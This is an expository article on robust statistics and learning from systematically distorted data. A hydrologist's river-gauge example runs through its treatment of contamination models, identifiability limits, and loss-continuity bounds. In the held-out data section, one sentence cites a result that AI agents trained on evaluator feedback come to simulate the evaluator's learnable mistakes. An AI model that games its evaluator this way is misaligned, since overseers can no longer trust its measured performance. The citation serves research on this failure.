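# Learning from systematically distorted data: which guarantees on a model's loss survive corruption

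## What does it mean to learn a true system from distorted data?

Learning from distorted data means fitting a model to examples that differ, in ways nobody has fully described, from the cases the model must handle well. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1960s as robust statistics, and computer scientists have studied it since the 1980s as learning with noise. Both look for guarantees, which are proofs that a model fitted to bad data still performs acceptably on good data if the distortion stays within a stated bound.

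The running example is a model that predicts a river's level from the previous day's rain. A hydrologist trains it on years of rainfall records, each paired with a reading from a gauge in the water. The true system is the river's actual response to rain. Case A represents a small fraction of outliers, with a faulty data logger replacing 5% of the readings with arbitrary values. Case B represents a small shift of all the data, with a badly mounted gauge making every reading 2 cm too high. Case C represents selective omission, with the gauge dropping readings more often during floods, although each reading that arrives is correct.

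### The guarantee for clean data

An example is a pair (x, y), here a day's rainfall and the river level that followed. The true distribution, written P, is the distribution of undistorted examples, the ones the model has to get right. The observed distribution, written P̃, is the one the training data actually come from. A model f turns each x into a prediction, and the model class is the set of candidates open to the training procedure, such as all straight lines. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) scores one prediction. Under squared loss, for instance, a forecast that misses by 5 cm costs 25. The risk of f is its average loss:

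L_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) distributed according to P.

Since there are two distributions, every model has two risks, its clean loss L_P(f) and its observed loss L_P̃(f). A model's excess loss is its risk minus the lowest risk of any model in the class. If no straight line fits the river well, even the best line has a high risk, but zero excess loss.

The standard training procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the model in the class with the lowest average loss on the training data. On clean data, ERM comes with a guarantee. If all losses lie between 0 and 1, the losses of a fixed model f on n independent examples are n independent numbers, each with expected value L_P(f), the model's risk. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the chance that their average differs from L_P(f) by more than t is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). For a class of M models,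 the chance that this happens for at least one of them is at most the sum of the individual bounds, 2M·exp(−2nt²). With 1,000 models, 2,500 examples and t = 0.05, this is below 1%, so with better than 99% probability every model's training loss lies within 0.05 of its risk. The model that ERM picks then has a risk at most 0.10 above the best in the class, because its own training loss may be up to 0.05 too low and the best model's up to 0.05 too high. For infinite classes, the bound uses a measure of richness called the VC dimension instead of M. Computer scientists call a guarantee of small error with high probability "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

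That argument holds even if the examples are false, as long as they are drawn independently from a single distribution and the risk is measured under that same distribution. Kearns and Li make this second condition explicit in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. If we train on P̃, the theorem still holds, but for L_P̃. In case B, ERM with squared loss, unlimited data and a class rich enough to contain the right curve produces a model that predicts 2 cm too high every day. Its observed excess loss is zero, but its clean excess loss is 2² = 4 cm², which no examination of the training data would reveal.

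### Errors that average out and errors that stay

Much bad data doesn't cause this problem. Suppose the gauge is right on average, but its readings have a standard deviation of 3 cm. The average of 10,000 such readings is typically off by 3/√10,000 = 0.03 cm, and more readings shrink the error further.

Wrong labels can be just as harmless. In the random label noise model from *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988), each label flips independently with the same probability ρ. Suppose a model forecasts only "flood" or "no flood" and is wrong on a share e of the true labels. It then disagrees with a share ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e of the noisy labels. At ρ = 0.2, a model with a true error of 10% appears to have 26%, and a model with 30% appears to have 38%. The noise raises both error rates but keeps their order, so ERM still finds the better model. Computing time need not be an obstacle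 either. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites well-known modifications that let many efficient algorithms reach arbitrarily high accuracy at any flip rate a fixed margin below one half.

Systematic error does not tend to cancel in this way. In case B, every reading contains the same 2 cm error, so the average does too, however many readings there are. A hydrologist who knew about the 2 cm could subtract them. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, by Diakonikolas and Kane, makes a similar point about random corruption, which is that a source of error people understand well enough becomes one more parameter of the model. The problem becomes hard when the hydrologist knows only a bound, say that at most 5% of the readings are wrong, and wants a guarantee that covers every distortion within it.

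Case A shows that errors can occur at random times and still not average out. Suppose the true level after days with the same rainfall is normally distributed with a mean of 120 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the logger writes 9999 in 5% of cases. The mean reading is then 0.95 × 120 + 0.05 × 9999, about 614 cm, and a larger error code would raise it further without limit. The median shifts far less. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, derives its largest possible shift in this setting as Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−ε))) standard deviations, where ε is the share of outliers and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. At ε = 0.05 that is about 0.066 standard deviations, or 0.7 cm, and a longer record does not reduce it. In the terms of *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025), the median is inconsistent under asymmetric contamination, meaning that it converges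 to the wrong value. The same paper finds that an estimator due to the statistician John Tukey is consistent under the contamination it studies, so the error caused by some outliers can disappear as the record grows. However, no estimator is safe against outliers that look like ordinary readings.

In case C every recorded reading is correct, but some readings are missing. Suppose floods occur on 10% of days and the gauge loses half of the flood readings. Floods then make up 5/95, or 5.3%, of the remaining readings. A model that is off by 4 cm on ordinary days and by 30 cm in floods has a clean loss, in average absolute error, of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 30 = 6.6 cm, but its observed loss is 5.4 cm. ERM on that record gives floods about half their true weight. If no model in the class does best on both floods and ordinary days, ERM will give up accuracy in floods to gain some on ordinary days.

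### Two distances between P and P̃

To bound the distortion, we need a way to measure it. One measure is total variation distance (TV), the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. If one reading in twenty changes from 120 to 9999, the probability of a reading above 5,000 rises from 0 to 1/20. No event's probability changes by more, so TV is 0.05. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the distributions within TV ε of P are the ones an opponent can reach by removing up to ε of P's probability and putting the same amount elsewhere. TV therefore describes both case A and case C, where the share of floods falls from 10% to 5.3% and the distance is about 0.047.

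Wasserstein distance (W1) is the least average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other. If readings of 100, 110 and 150 cm each rise by 2 cm, moving every point back takes an average of 2 cm. No other matching has a smaller average, so W1 is 2 cm. W1 is the distance for case B. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) makes the same distinction, using TV for a fraction of outliers or deletions and W1 for data that are all slightly off.

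The choice of distance matters a good deal. The three shifted readings share no values with the originals, so their TV distance is 1, the maximum. The error codes of case A give a TV distance of only 0.05 but a W1 distance of about 494 cm. The contrast is smaller when the river level itself varies widely. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm, a 2 cm shift gives a TV distance of only about 0.08. Real records may well suffer from both a bad logger and a bad mounting. *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (2024) calls these two kinds of damage global and local. In *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024) allow both at once, with an ε fraction of samples altered arbitrarily and the rest moved by a bounded average amount.

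TV contamination can both add false data and remove true data, and which does more damage depends on the task. Diakonikolas and Kane regard removal as the much easier problem in many settings. One added point can move a mean arbitrarily far, whereas one deletion has a large effect only if the data already contained an extreme value. Removal can be the harder problem when learning an entire distribution. Blanc and colleagues report that, with unlimited computation, added data make this task no harder than it is with clean data, while removals can make it strictly harder. For deciding which of two known distributions produced a sample, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, find that additive, subtractive and TV contamination require comparable numbers of examples after ε is rescaled by a constant factor. They also find that a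 tiny change in ε can make this number jump, which makes it hard to choose a sample size when the corruption rate is a guess.

### What the adversary may do

A guarantee that covers every distortion within a bound amounts to a guarantee against an opponent, called the adversary, who picks the worst one. The distortion need not be deliberate. Kearns and Li have in mind an occasionally faulty teacher or unreliable transmission equipment, where errors may be rare but leave the data "badly mangled by highly unpredictable forces". The main models differ in what the adversary knows and may do. In each of them, ε is the corruption rate.

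| Model | What the adversary sees | What the adversary may change |
|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | The true system and P, but no sample | Chooses a distribution of outliers Q; the data then come from P̃ = (1−ε)P + εQ |
| Malicious noise | The true system, P, the learner's internal state and all earlier examples, but no later ones | Each example falls into the adversary's hands with probability ε, independently of the others; the adversary may then replace both input and label |
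| Nasty noise (strong contamination) | The whole clean sample, as well as the true system, P and the learning algorithm | Picks about an ε fraction of the examples and replaces them at will |
| Agnostic noise | The true system and P, but no sample | Labels only: they come from a function that disagrees with the true one on at most an ε fraction of inputs |

The step from malicious to nasty noise is larger than it looks, because the nasty adversary chooses which readings to corrupt. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 readings come from floods and ε = 5%. Under malicious noise, the adversary controls about 500 readings picked at random, of which about 50 are flood readings. Under nasty noise, it can replace 500 flood readings with ordinary ones, which comes close to recreating case C. Blanc and colleagues likewise explain that the nasty adversary can both remove and add data, while the malicious one can,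 roughly speaking, only add it. Given unlimited computing time, ERM still keeps the error to a small multiple of ε under both. Case B doesn't fit the table well because it changes every reading. Unless the river's natural scatter hides the shift, only a corruption rate near 1 would cover it.

Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, points out that researchers measure error under agnostic noise in two ways, against the true function or against the corrupted one that produced the labels. The first is a clean loss and the second an observed loss. Both are called error, but they can differ by as much as ε, so readers can mistake a guarantee on one for a guarantee on the other.

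The oldest of these ideas comes from Tukey, who asked in 1960 what happens when a distribution deviates slightly from the normal. His example, described in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017), showed how badly classical procedures such as maximum likelihood can fail in that case. *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Huber, 1964, reprinted 1992) built a theory on contaminated normal distributions and found estimators, between the mean and the median, that are the most robust of their kind. According to *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (2009), this mixture model shaped decades of practice, in which statisticians looked for cases that seemed to come from the minority component and reduced their weight.

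In computer science, Valiant's *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985) gave the first learning algorithms that provably tolerate arbitrary errors of this kind, a year after he introduced PAC learning. Kearns and Li (full paper 1993) studied the largest malicious error rate that any algorithm could tolerate. In *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (1999, journal version 2002), Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz let the adversary see the sample before corrupting it. Blanc traces agnostic noise to Haussler (1992) and to Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994).

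Zhu and colleagues note that with unlimited data, it makes no difference whether the adversary acts before or after the sample is drawn. Either way, the hydrologist knows P̃ exactly and can compute any model's observed loss, but she does not know P. Besides P̃, she has only her assumptions about the gauge, the loss and the river. The question is what guarantees she can get from these about a model's loss under P.

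## Why can more data not remove a systematic distortion?

A longer record only improves the hydrologist's estimate of the observed distribution P̃. If two different rivers, each with its own faulty gauge, would produce the same P̃, she can't tell which river she has even if she knows P̃ exactly. Her error therefore has a lower limit that does not depend on how many readings she collects.

### The two-worlds argument

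Suppose she wants to estimate one number, such as the river's mean level. Its true value is θ₁ in world 1 and θ₂ in world 2, but the gauges distort the readings so that both worlds produce the same P̃.

1. A method is any rule that turns a set of readings into an estimate, with or without the help of random numbers.
2. The readings have the same distribution in both worlds, so the estimates do too.
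3. Whatever the estimate turns out to be, its distances from θ₁ and θ₂ add up to at least the gap between θ₁ and θ₂. At least one of these distances is therefore half the gap or more.
4. It follows that the chance of such an error in world 1 and the chance of such an error in world 2 add up to at least 1. In at least one of the worlds, the method errs by half the gap or more with a probability of at least 50%.

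None of these steps depends on the number of readings. With squared distances, the limit becomes a quarter of the squared gap. Statisticians call this argument a case of Le Cam's two-point method, and economists say that the parameter is "not identified". Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, point out that parameters are normally not identified under the assumptions of robust estimation, and they see no obvious reason to seek a single best estimate there.

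No rule can guarantee an error smaller than half the gap in both worlds, but a rule can still do well in one of them. For example, a rule that always answers θ₁ is perfect in world 1.

### When outliers can hide the difference

Under Huber contamination, a share ε of the data comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution. Chen, Gao and Ren (2017) show in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* that two true distributions P₁ and P₂ can produce the same contaminated distribution P̃, and so look the same in the data, whenever the total variation distance between P₁ and P₂ is at most ε/(1−ε).

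The proof, which *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) gives in a few lines, consists of adding to each distribution whatever the other has in excess. Let p₁ and p₂ be the densities, and let their TV distance t be exactly ε/(1−ε). In world 1, the outliers fall only where p₂ is larger than p₁, with density (p₂ − p₁)/t. Since ε/t = 1−ε, the observed density there is

(1−ε)p₁ + (1−ε)(p₂ − p₁) = (1−ε)p₂,

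and everywhere else it is (1−ε)p₁. The observed density is thus (1−ε) times the larger of p₁ and p₂ at every point. Doing the same in world 2, with the roles swapped, gives exactly the same result. If P₁ and P₂ are closer than ε/(1−ε), the adversary needs fewer outliers. If they are further apart, no choice of outliers can make the two worlds match.

Other distortions have similar thresholds. If the gauge can only lose readings, up to a share ε of them, a calculation by Vallinayagam and colleagues implies that the two worlds can produce the same distribution of recorded readings when P₁ and P₂ are up to ε apart in TV distance. If an adversary can replace the true distribution with any other within TV distance ε, the threshold is 2ε, because an equal mixture of P₁ and P₂ then lies within ε of both.

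In case C, suppose a river floods on 10% of days and the gauge loses half the flood readings. Then 5.3% of the recorded readings come from floods. A river that floods on 5.3% of days and has a perfect gauge would produce the same percentage. Because the data look the same in both cases, any estimate of the flood frequency is off by at least 2.4 percentage points in one of them, however long the record is.

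### Two coins

Take a fair coin and a biased one that lands heads with probability 0.55. The TV distance between them is 0.05. Let the corruption rate be ε = 1/21, or about 4.76%, so that ε/(1−ε) = 1/20 = 0.05, which just meets the condition. The adversary replaces a share ε of the fair coin's flips with heads and the same share of the biased coin's flips with tails:

- Fair coin with extra heads: 20/21 × 0.50 + 1/21 = 11/21
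- Biased coin with extra tails: 20/21 × 0.55 = 11/21

Both now show heads with probability 11/21, or about 0.524. Someone who has watched ten million flips knows this probability very precisely but still can't tell which coin produced them. Every estimator of the true heads probability is off by at least 0.025 in one of the two worlds. If we use the estimate to forecast further flips of the uncorrupted coin and score the forecast by squared loss, the clean excess loss in that world is at least 0.025² = 0.000625.

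An estimate can also attain this floor. If a share ε of the flips is corrupt and a share h of all flips shows heads, the true probability can lie anywhere between (h−ε)/(1−ε) and h/(1−ε). Here that range runs from 0.50 to 0.55, so its midpoint, 0.525, is off by at most 0.025. Horowitz and Manski favour reporting such ranges and show that they often exist even when the exact value cannot be determined.

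The sampling error of n flips is about 0.5/√n. It is 0.05 at 100 flips and 0.025 at 400, where it equals the floor. With 10,000 flips, the sampling error falls to 0.005, but the guaranteed error is still at least 0.025, so more data hardly helps beyond a few hundred flips.

At lower corruption rates, more data does help, because the adversary cannot fully close the gap between the two coins' heads probabilities. The table shows how close the adversary can bring them, and how many flips it takes to reduce the sampling error to half of the remaining gap.

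| Corruption rate ε | Smallest gap between the observed heads probabilities | Flips until the sampling error is half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 400 |
| 1.25% | 0.037 | about 740 |
| 4% | 0.008 | about 15,600 |
| 4.7% | 0.00065 | about 2.4 million |
| 1/21 (4.76%) | 0 | no number is enough |

The top of the table fits a general rule that Vallinayagam and colleagues record: if ε is at most a quarter of the TV distance t between two distributions, a constant multiple of 1/t² examples is enough to tell them apart. They also show that if someone guesses ε slightly too low, then for some pairs of distributions the standard robust test's two error probabilities add up to nearly 1 as the sample grows, which is no better than ignoring the data.

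### How high the floor is for the river

In case A, where ε is 5%, suppose again that the true levels after days with the same rainfall are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Two such distributions meet the condition for looking alike if their means are 1.3 cm apart, so every method errs by at least 0.66 cm in one of the worlds. Outliers can shift the median by at most the same amount (rounded earlier to 0.7 cm), so no method can improve on the median in this setting without better assumptions. The median's sampling error falls to 0.66 cm after roughly 360 such days. For small ε, *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* puts the minimum error at about 1.25ε standard deviations, and at twice that if the adversary can remove readings as well as add them.

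Reaching the floor takes more data when there are more quantities to estimate. For the mean of a normal distribution in d dimensions, Chen and colleagues prove that the best possible squared error is of the order of d/n or ε², whichever is larger. More data therefore stops helping at around n = d/ε². If 5% of the data is corrupted (ε = 0.05), that is 400 examples for one dimension and 40,000 for a hundred, leaving constants aside. The result also means that up to about √(nd) outliers do no noticeable harm, because their effect is no larger than the sampling error. As the dataset grows, this number becomes a smaller share of the data. In one dimension, it is 100 out of 10,000 examples (1%), but 1,000 out of a million (0.1%).

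According to *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026), Huber contamination keeps estimates of covariances and linear regressions, like estimates of the mean, from converging to the truth, even when the clean data are normal. Something similar can happen when language models learn from an automatic checker's scores of their answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), some systematic errors in the checker make performance level off below the optimum during training.

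### Offsets and held-out data

The two-worlds argument requires only that P̃ be the same in both worlds, so it also covers case B, where every reading is 2 cm too high. A river with a mean level of 120 cm and an accurate gauge produces the same readings as a river that is 2 cm lower every day with a gauge that reads 2 cm high, or one that is 10 cm lower every day with a gauge that reads 10 cm high. The offset therefore can't be determined from the readings, and without a limit on its size, the error can be arbitrarily large.

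A bound on the offset does help. Zhu and colleagues note that a distortion of Wasserstein size ε can move the mean by at most ε. If the hydrologist knows that the gauge is off by at most 2 cm in either direction, she can use the readings uncorrected and be sure of the mean to within 2 cm. She can't guarantee a smaller error, because the true mean could be 2 cm above or 2 cm below the recorded one, and any estimate would be off by at least 2 cm in one of those cases. To find the actual offset, she needs information from outside the record. A surveyor could measure the height of the gauge, or the hydrologist could compare its readings with a few from an instrument she trusts.

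If she fits her model to half the record and tests it on the other half, she can catch a model that has merely memorised its training data. But the held-out readings come from the same gauge, so the test measures observed loss. In case B, the model that predicts 2 cm too high therefore beats the correct one, and a longer test record only makes this more certain. Cross-validation and any other check that uses only the record have the same weakness, because the argument covers every rule that turns readings into an answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result for AI agents that learn from an evaluator's feedback: if the evaluator's training mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent ends up simulating the evaluator.

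### What can break the tie

This argument applies only if the hydrologist has no grounds for ruling out either world. If she has such grounds, the same record may be enough.

Her grounds may be an assumption about the true distribution. Suppose we know that the coin's heads probability is either 0.50 or 0.60. With ε = 1/21, the adversary can raise the fair coin's observed heads probability to at most 0.524 and lower the other coin's to at least 0.571, so with enough flips we can tell which coin we have. In case A, the hydrologist makes this kind of assumption without noticing it. Her record, with its 9999s, could also come from a perfect logger on a river that really rises to 9,999 cm on 5% of days. She rules out that possibility because her river doesn't rise by a hundred metres. Zhu and colleagues explain that some restriction on the true distribution is generally necessary, because a tiny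 probability of a sufficiently extreme value can move a mean by any distance.

A weaker restriction raises the floor. Suppose she knows only that extreme levels are about as rare as under a normal distribution. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* describes two worlds that then become admissible. In one, the true distribution is a normal curve without its upper tail, and the outliers supply exactly the missing part. In the other, the same happens with the lower tail. In both worlds, the recorded levels follow the same normal curve. With a tail of 5%, the true means lie 1.1 cm below and 1.1 cm above the centre of the curve, so the floor rises from 0.66 cm to at least 1.1 cm. The largest gap that remains between admissible worlds is called the modulus of continuity.

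She may instead know something about the distortion. If she knows that the adversary replaced exactly one flip in 21, always with heads, she can calculate the true probability from the observed 11/21: (11/21 − 1/21)/(20/21) = 0.50. Less knowledge can also be enough. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) reports that the error can shrink to zero for some distributions, including the normal, if the outliers are shifted copies of the ordinary data.

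Someone who starts out believing that the fair coin with extra heads is three times as likely as the biased coin with extra tails will still believe exactly that after a million flips. Each possible sequence of flips has the same probability in both worlds, so no sequence can change her odds.

Manski (2003) states in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* that inference always requires assumptions about the population and the sampling process, as well as data. In the river example, these are assumptions about the river and the gauge. Every positive result about learning from distorted data depends on at least one of these two kinds of assumption, and many depend on both.

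The record can sometimes show that such an assumption is false. If the hydrologist assumes normal levels and at most 5% outliers, and then finds 9999 in 30% of the readings, at least one of those assumptions is wrong. But the record can't confirm an assumption that she uses to choose between two possibilities that would produce the same readings. She has to justify that assumption from what she knows about rivers and gauges.

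## Which continuity assumptions carry a guarantee from the distorted data to the truth?

Suppose the hydrologist has good reason to accept a bound on the distortion, for example that at most 5% of her readings are wrong, or that none is off by more than 2 cm. She can compute any model's observed loss and wants to know what it implies about the clean loss. For that she needs the loss to be continuous, meaning that a small change in the distribution changes the loss only slightly. A loss can be continuous under one measure of distortion and not under another.

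### From observed loss to clean loss

One way to compare P with P̃ is to pair each true example with an observed one, keeping the pairs as alike as possible. *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (Chao and Dobriban, 2023) explains that a bound on TV limits the probability that paired examples differ at all, whereas a bound on W1 limits the average distance between them. Each bound leads directly to an inequality.

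For TV, suppose that all losses lie between 0 and B. If at most a share ε of the pairs differ, the other pairs contribute the same loss to both averages, and a pair that differs can contribute a difference of at most B. Therefore

|L_P(f) − L_P̃(f)| ≤ Bε.

For W1, suppose that moving an example by a distance r never changes its loss by more than K·r. Mathematicians call K the Lipschitz constant. If the members of a pair are ε apart on average, their losses differ by at most Kε on average, so

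|L_P(f) − L_P̃(f)| ≤ Kε.

Here ε is a distance rather than a fraction. If only the river levels are distorted and the loss is the absolute error, K is 1. In case B, where every reading is 2 cm too high, a model's clean and observed errors therefore differ by at most 2 cm. This bound cannot be improved, because ERM with a rich enough class has an observed error of 0 and a clean error of 2 cm. If the rainfall figures are wrong too, K also depends on the model. For example, if a model predicts 3 cm more water for each extra millimetre of rain, a rainfall error of 1 mm can change its loss by up to 3 cm.

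Huber contamination gives a third inequality. Because P̃ = (1−ε)P + εQ, the observed loss is a weighted average:

L_P̃(f) = (1−ε)L_P(f) + εL_Q(f).

If the loss is never negative, neither is L_Q(f), and dropping that term gives

L_P(f) ≤ L_P̃(f)/(1−ε).

This holds even if the loss has no upper bound. Outliers lower a model's average loss most when the model predicts them perfectly, and even then they only multiply it by 1−ε.

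Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1, ε is 5% and a model's observed loss is 0.08. Under Huber contamination, its clean loss is at most 0.08/0.95 = 0.084. It is lowest if every outlier has a loss of 1, which gives (0.08 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.032. Under TV contamination, its clean loss is between 0.03 and 0.13. The upper end is much higher because the adversary can replace the 5% of days on which the model does worst with days it predicts perfectly.

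When a gauge only loses readings, as in case C, the clean loss is (1−ε) times the observed loss plus ε times the average loss on the missing readings, where ε is the share of readings missing. In the earlier example, the gauge lost 5% of all readings, all from floods, on which the model was off by 30 cm. The observed loss was 5.4 cm, so the clean loss was 0.95 × 5.4 + 0.05 × 30 ≈ 6.6 cm.

| Distortion at ε = 5%, observed loss 0.08 | Clean loss if all losses lie between 0 and 1 | Upper limit if losses have no maximum |
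|---|---|---|
| Outliers added (Huber contamination) | 0.032 to 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Readings lost | 0.076 to 0.126 | none |
| Readings replaced (TV contamination) | 0.03 to 0.13 | none |

Missing data are therefore more dangerous than false data when certifying a given model, though the reverse is usually true when estimating a mean.

The inequalities hold for all models at once, so they apply even though the hydrologist chose hers using distorted data. Held-out readings measure only observed loss, but with a bound on the distortion she can use the inequalities to convert it into a bound on the clean loss. With 10,000 held-out readings, Hoeffding's inequality puts the observed loss within about 0.016 of the measured one with 99% probability. Under Huber contamination, this margin raises the upper limit on the clean loss from 0.084 to about 0.101.

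### What fitting to distorted data costs

So far the model was given. Now let f̂ be the model in the class with the lowest observed loss and f* the one with the lowest clean loss. Under Huber contamination with a non-negative loss:

1. (1−ε)L_P(f̂) ≤ L_P̃(f̂), by the third inequality.
2. L_P̃(f̂) ≤ L_P̃(f*), because f̂ has the lowest observed loss.
3. L_P̃(f*) = (1−ε)L_P(f*) + εL_Q(f*), by the definition of P̃.

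Dividing by 1−ε gives

L_P(f̂) ≤ L_P(f*) + (ε/(1−ε))·L_Q(f*).

With finite data, f̂ has the lowest training loss but not necessarily the lowest observed risk. If every model's training loss is within t of its observed risk, using training loss adds an error of 2t to step 2 and 2t/(1−ε) to the final bound.

With losses between 0 and 1 and ε = 5%, the distortion adds at most 0.05/0.95 = 0.053 to the clean excess loss. Under TV contamination it adds at most 2Bε, which is 0.10 here, because the hydrologist has to apply the inequality once to f̂ and once to f*. For the same reason, it adds at most 2Kε under W1.

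The extra term under Huber contamination depends on how badly the best model predicts the outliers. It is small if the outliers are copies of ordinary readings and very large if they are 9999s. Suppose the days all have the same rainfall, their true mean level is 120 cm, and the model predicts a single level for all of them. Under squared loss, L_Q(f*) is 9,879², or about 98 million cm², and the bound on the excess loss is about 5.1 million cm². The actual excess loss is about 244,000 cm², because ERM predicts the mean of the record, which is 494 cm too high.

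Under absolute loss, the bound allows an excess loss of 520 cm. But ERM now predicts the median, which the outliers shift by only 0.7 cm, and the true excess loss is about 0.02 cm. A method can therefore perform well even when its bound is useless. The bound holds for every clean distribution and every outlier, and it does not depend on how many ordinary readings lie close to the median, even though these readings limit how far outliers can shift it.

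### The loss has to suit the distance

The 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, is continuous in TV, with B = 1, but not in W1. Suppose a model forecasts a flood whenever rainfall exceeds 50 mm, in a place where it rains 50.1 mm every day and the river never floods. Given the true rainfall, the model is wrong every day. If the rain gauge reads 0.2 mm too low, it records 49.9 mm every day and the model appears to be right every day. W1 is only 0.2 mm, but the clean loss is 1 and the observed loss is 0. A smaller offset would produce the same gap if the true rainfall were closer to the threshold.

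An assumption about how rainfall is distributed can limit the effect of distortion. If every band of rainfall, however narrow, contains at most 1% of days per millimetre of width, a constant offset of 0.2 mm moves at most 0.2% of days across the threshold. But an adversary who may distort the record by 0.2 mm on average can still move about 2√(0.01 × 0.2), or 9%, of days across by concentrating all the distortion on the days nearest the threshold.

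The hydrologist can also use a softened loss that is 1 for a wrong forecast and, for a correct one, falls linearly from 1 at the threshold to 0 at a distance of 5 mm. This loss is never below the 0–1 loss, and its Lipschitz constant is 1/5 per millimetre, so the clean error rate is at most the observed softened loss plus 0.2/5 = 0.04. In exchange for this guarantee, she has to count correct forecasts near the threshold as partly wrong.

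The mean is continuous in W1 but not in TV, since moving 5% of the readings by a distance D shifts the mean by 0.05·D, and D has no limit. Average squared error is not continuous in either distance. If one reading in 10,000 is off by 1,000 cm, W1 is 0.1 cm, but the average squared error can change by about 100 cm². If one in a million is off by 100,000 cm, W1 is still 0.1 cm, but the change can be about 10,000 cm². For this reason, Hable and Christmann (2009) consider only Lipschitz losses in *Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines*.

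| Quantity, if only the river levels are distorted | Continuous in TV | Continuous in W1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean level | no | yes, K = 1 |
| Average absolute error | no | yes, K = 1 |
| Average squared error | no | no |
| Average absolute error, capped at 30 cm per day | yes, B = 30 cm | yes, K = 1 |

A capped loss also gives a guarantee for the mixed damage that Nietert and colleagues study. If a faulty logger replaces 5% of the readings and a bad mounting shifts the rest by 2 cm, the average capped errors on the clean and observed data differ by at most 0.05 × 30 + 2 = 3.5 cm. But a loss capped at 30 cm treats a 3 m error the same as a 30 cm error, so this guarantee doesn't limit how large the errors are on the worst days.

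### The modulus of continuity

None of these inequalities uses any knowledge of the river. The modulus of continuity does. Let G be the set of true distributions that the hydrologist considers possible, D the distance in which she measures distortion, and θ*(P) the best model for P. Then

m(t) = sup { L(P₁, θ*(P₂)) : P₁ and P₂ in G, D(P₁, P₂) ≤ t },

where L(P₁, θ*(P₂)) is the loss under P₁ of the model that is best for P₂, and sup stands for the largest value (or the limit that the values approach). It is the most she can lose by mistaking one admissible river for another that is at most t away.

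Suppose G consists of all normal distributions with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the model is an estimate of the mean level, and the loss is the estimate's distance from the true mean. Two such distributions with means Δ cm apart have a TV distance of 2Φ(Δ/20) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This distance is at most 0.10 when Δ is at most about 2.5 cm, so the modulus m(0.10) is about 2.5 cm. If G contains every distribution, the modulus m(t) is infinite for any t above zero. If G contains only a coin with a heads probability of 0.50 and one with 0.60, the modulus is zero for every t below 0.10, because the TV distance between the two coins is 0.10.

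### Projecting the record onto the admissible distributions

To turn the modulus into a guarantee, the hydrologist can find the admissible distribution P̂ closest to the observed one and use the best model for P̂. Statisticians call this minimum-distance projection. Zhu and colleagues credit Donoho and Liu with the lemma that if the distortion is at most ε, this model's loss under the true distribution is at most m(2ε).

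1. The true distribution P is in G and lies within ε of P̃. The closest member of G, P̂, therefore also lies within ε of P̃.
2. By the triangle inequality, D(P, P̂) ≤ D(P, P̃) + D(P̃, P̂) ≤ 2ε.
3. P and P̂ are both in G and at most 2ε apart, so the loss under P of the best model for P̂ is at most m(2ε).

Only P and P̂ have to be admissible, so the observed distribution P̃ can be as strange as the adversary chooses. The loss can be of any kind. The procedure doesn't require knowing ε, but a hydrologist who knows it can choose any admissible distribution within ε of P̃ and have the same guarantee.

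For the normal river levels and ε = 5%, the lemma guarantees an error of at most 2.5 cm. In case A, the projection recovers the true mean exactly with unlimited data, because the record's TV distance to the normal distribution centred on 120 cm is 0.05 and every other normal distribution in G is further away.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this kind of correction with a more pessimistic approach, distributionally robust optimisation, which considers all distributions near the observed one and picks the model with the lowest worst-case loss over them. This approach suits changes that happen after training, when the adversary acts last. If the distortion came before training, the statistician acts last and can try to undo it. In case A, that means recognising that the 9999s are impossible, which someone who only guards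 against further changes to the record would not do.

If the loss behaves like a distance, Zhu and colleagues show that no method can guarantee a loss below half of m(2ε) under TV or W1. The proof applies the two-worlds argument to two admissible distributions 2ε apart. For the river, this lower bound is 1.26 cm. The median achieves it, because 5% TV contamination can push the observed median no further than the true 45th or 55th percentile, each 1.26 cm from the centre.

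Donoho and Liu (1988), in *The "Automatic" Robustness of Minimum Distance Functionals*, prove a similar factor of two. Projection is at most twice as sensitive to distortions, measured in the distance it minimizes, as the best method that gives the right answer on undistorted data. They call this robustness "formal" because the distortions that count as small in that distance may not include the ones that occur in practice. For example, projecting in TV gives practically no protection against a 2 cm offset if the river's natural scatter is only a few millimetres.

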